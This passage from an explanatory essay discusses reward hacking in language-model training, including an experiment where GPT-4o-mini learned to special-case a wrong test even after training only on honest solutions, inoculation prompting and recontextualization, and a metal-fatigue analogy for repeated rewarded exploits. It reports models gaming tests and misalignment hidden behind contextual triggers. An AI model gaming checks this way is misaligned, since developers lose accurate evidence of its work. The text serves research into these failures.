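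In all these experiments, the harm came from exploits that the models learned to use. The results give developers a reason to close the exploits a model is likely to find, as the repaired tests in Jose and Stastny's experiment showed, but no reason to fear exploits that stay unused. They also make the typical-case standard harder to meet, because a developer who tolerates a harmless-looking exploit can't call the resulting policy acceptable after checking only its training tasks.

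Inoculation prompting is the hardest result to fit into either standard. It can produce a much better policy without changing the reward or its exploits, so the worst-case assessment of the reward stays the same. The policy may also be less safe than it looks, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the ones in training.

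### A worse policy from correct answers

Even when a reward has no errors for a policy to exploit, training on it can be unsafe. Azarbal and colleagues built such a case in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

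The experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The team discarded every hack, using another model as a judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 honest solutions together with the reasoning that led to them.
3. They removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on these solutions.
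4. They measured hacking on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked more than the original, even though it was trained only on honest solutions. Hacking fell when the team left the instruction in the training prompts. The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a wrong test in 20%. Training on this reasoning without the instruction would have taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted.

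The effect depended on the starting model. When the team trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in.

Turner, who had suggested that correct labels might not be enough, called the result a win for the reinforcement view. A commenter pointed out that the experiment tests only part of that view. Training on written reasoning makes the same words more likely in future, but through whatever internal change is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that produced them. Turner had made a related correction to the 2022 essay, which now describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Other commenters proposed training on the answers without the reasoning to show how much of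 the effect the reasoning causes, and the team agreed that this would be valuable.

The experiment also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The two are similar here, because a reward of 1 for honest solutions and 0 for hacks would also reinforce only the honest ones. The larger difference from ordinary training is that the model wrote the solutions under one prompt and learned from them under another. The team says this is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

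Even so, the experiment shows that an ungameable reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. No hack received credit, so the labels met the worst-case standard on the training data, but the policy got worse. The same training fails the typical-case standard, which also requires an acceptable policy. The reinforcement view therefore allows a reward to be wrong about behaviour that never occurs, but it adds this requirement because giving the right score to an honest answer can still strengthen bad reasoning behind it.

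Azarbal describes a method called recontextualization, which uses the same mechanism in reverse. The model writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then is trained on those answers under more permissive prompts. The aim is for the model to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour. Like inoculation, this method leaves the reward function unchanged.

### A comparison with metal fatigue

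Earlier comparisons between rewards and structures were about whether one load could exceed a structure's strength. An exploit that does little harm each time but gradually changes the policy is more like metal fatigue. Repeated loads can make a crack grow in steel even if each load is far too small to break the steel. Wöhler, the railway engineer who recommended an early safety factor, studied this problem in railway axles.

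Engineers test how many cycles of a given stress a part can survive. For many welded steel joints, halving the stress allows roughly eight times as many cycles. Miner's rule, named after the American engineer Milton Miner, adds up the damage from different stresses:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … + nₖ/Nₖ

Here n is the number of cycles the part has undergone at one stress level, and N is the number that would break it at that level alone. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

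A joint that can survive 2 million cycles at a stress of 80 megapascals can survive about 16 million at 40 megapascals and 250,000 at 160.

| Stress (megapascals) | Cycles so far | Cycles to failure | Share of life used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 million | 16 million | 0.25 |
| 80 | 1 million | 2 million | 0.50 |
| 160 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 0.20 |

The joint has used 95% of its life, but it would pass a strength check because even the largest stress is less than half of what would break ordinary structural steel in a single pull.

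For a reward, a cycle would correspond to an update that strengthens an exploit, and the stress to how much that update changes the model's wider conduct. This is an analogy, not an established theory of training, but it explains why surviving an exploit once is different from tolerating it repeatedly. Inoculation prompting also fits the analogy, since the prompt may change how much damage each rewarded hack does, much as salt water shortens the fatigue life of steel without changing the loads.

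The analogy fails if we count hacks instead of updates. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment rose as models learned to hack. In the runs with added documents, it then stayed level while the models kept hacking. Training reinforces only attempts that score above average, so a hack that scores 1 is strongly reinforced when three other attempts at the same problem score 0. Once all four attempts are hacks, none scores above average and the network stops changing. A model can therefore keep hacking thousands of times with little further damage of this kind.

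Other differences make it impossible to calculate a safe number of rewarded exploits. Nobody has measured an equivalent of N for an exploit, and it would vary between models, since Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked extensively without much wider misconduct. Even runs with the same model and settings gave different results. Miner's rule also ignores the order of loads, a known weakness for metals and probably a worse one for training. In the Countdown experiments, a few tainted examples did most of their damage by preparing the model for later reward training. Finally, further training may reverse a change in a policy, whereas a fatigue crack doesn't close when the load stops.

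Engineers check strength and fatigue separately because a structure can pass one check and fail the other. Reward designers have the same reason to ask both how much harm an exploit could do when a model uses it and how repeatedly rewarding it changes the model. Experimenters could study the second effect by keeping the model and tasks fixed while varying the share of rewarded exploits and when in training they occur. Until someone does this for a given kind of model, a developer can only test for wider misconduct at intervals during training, as engineers inspect an old bridge for cracks.
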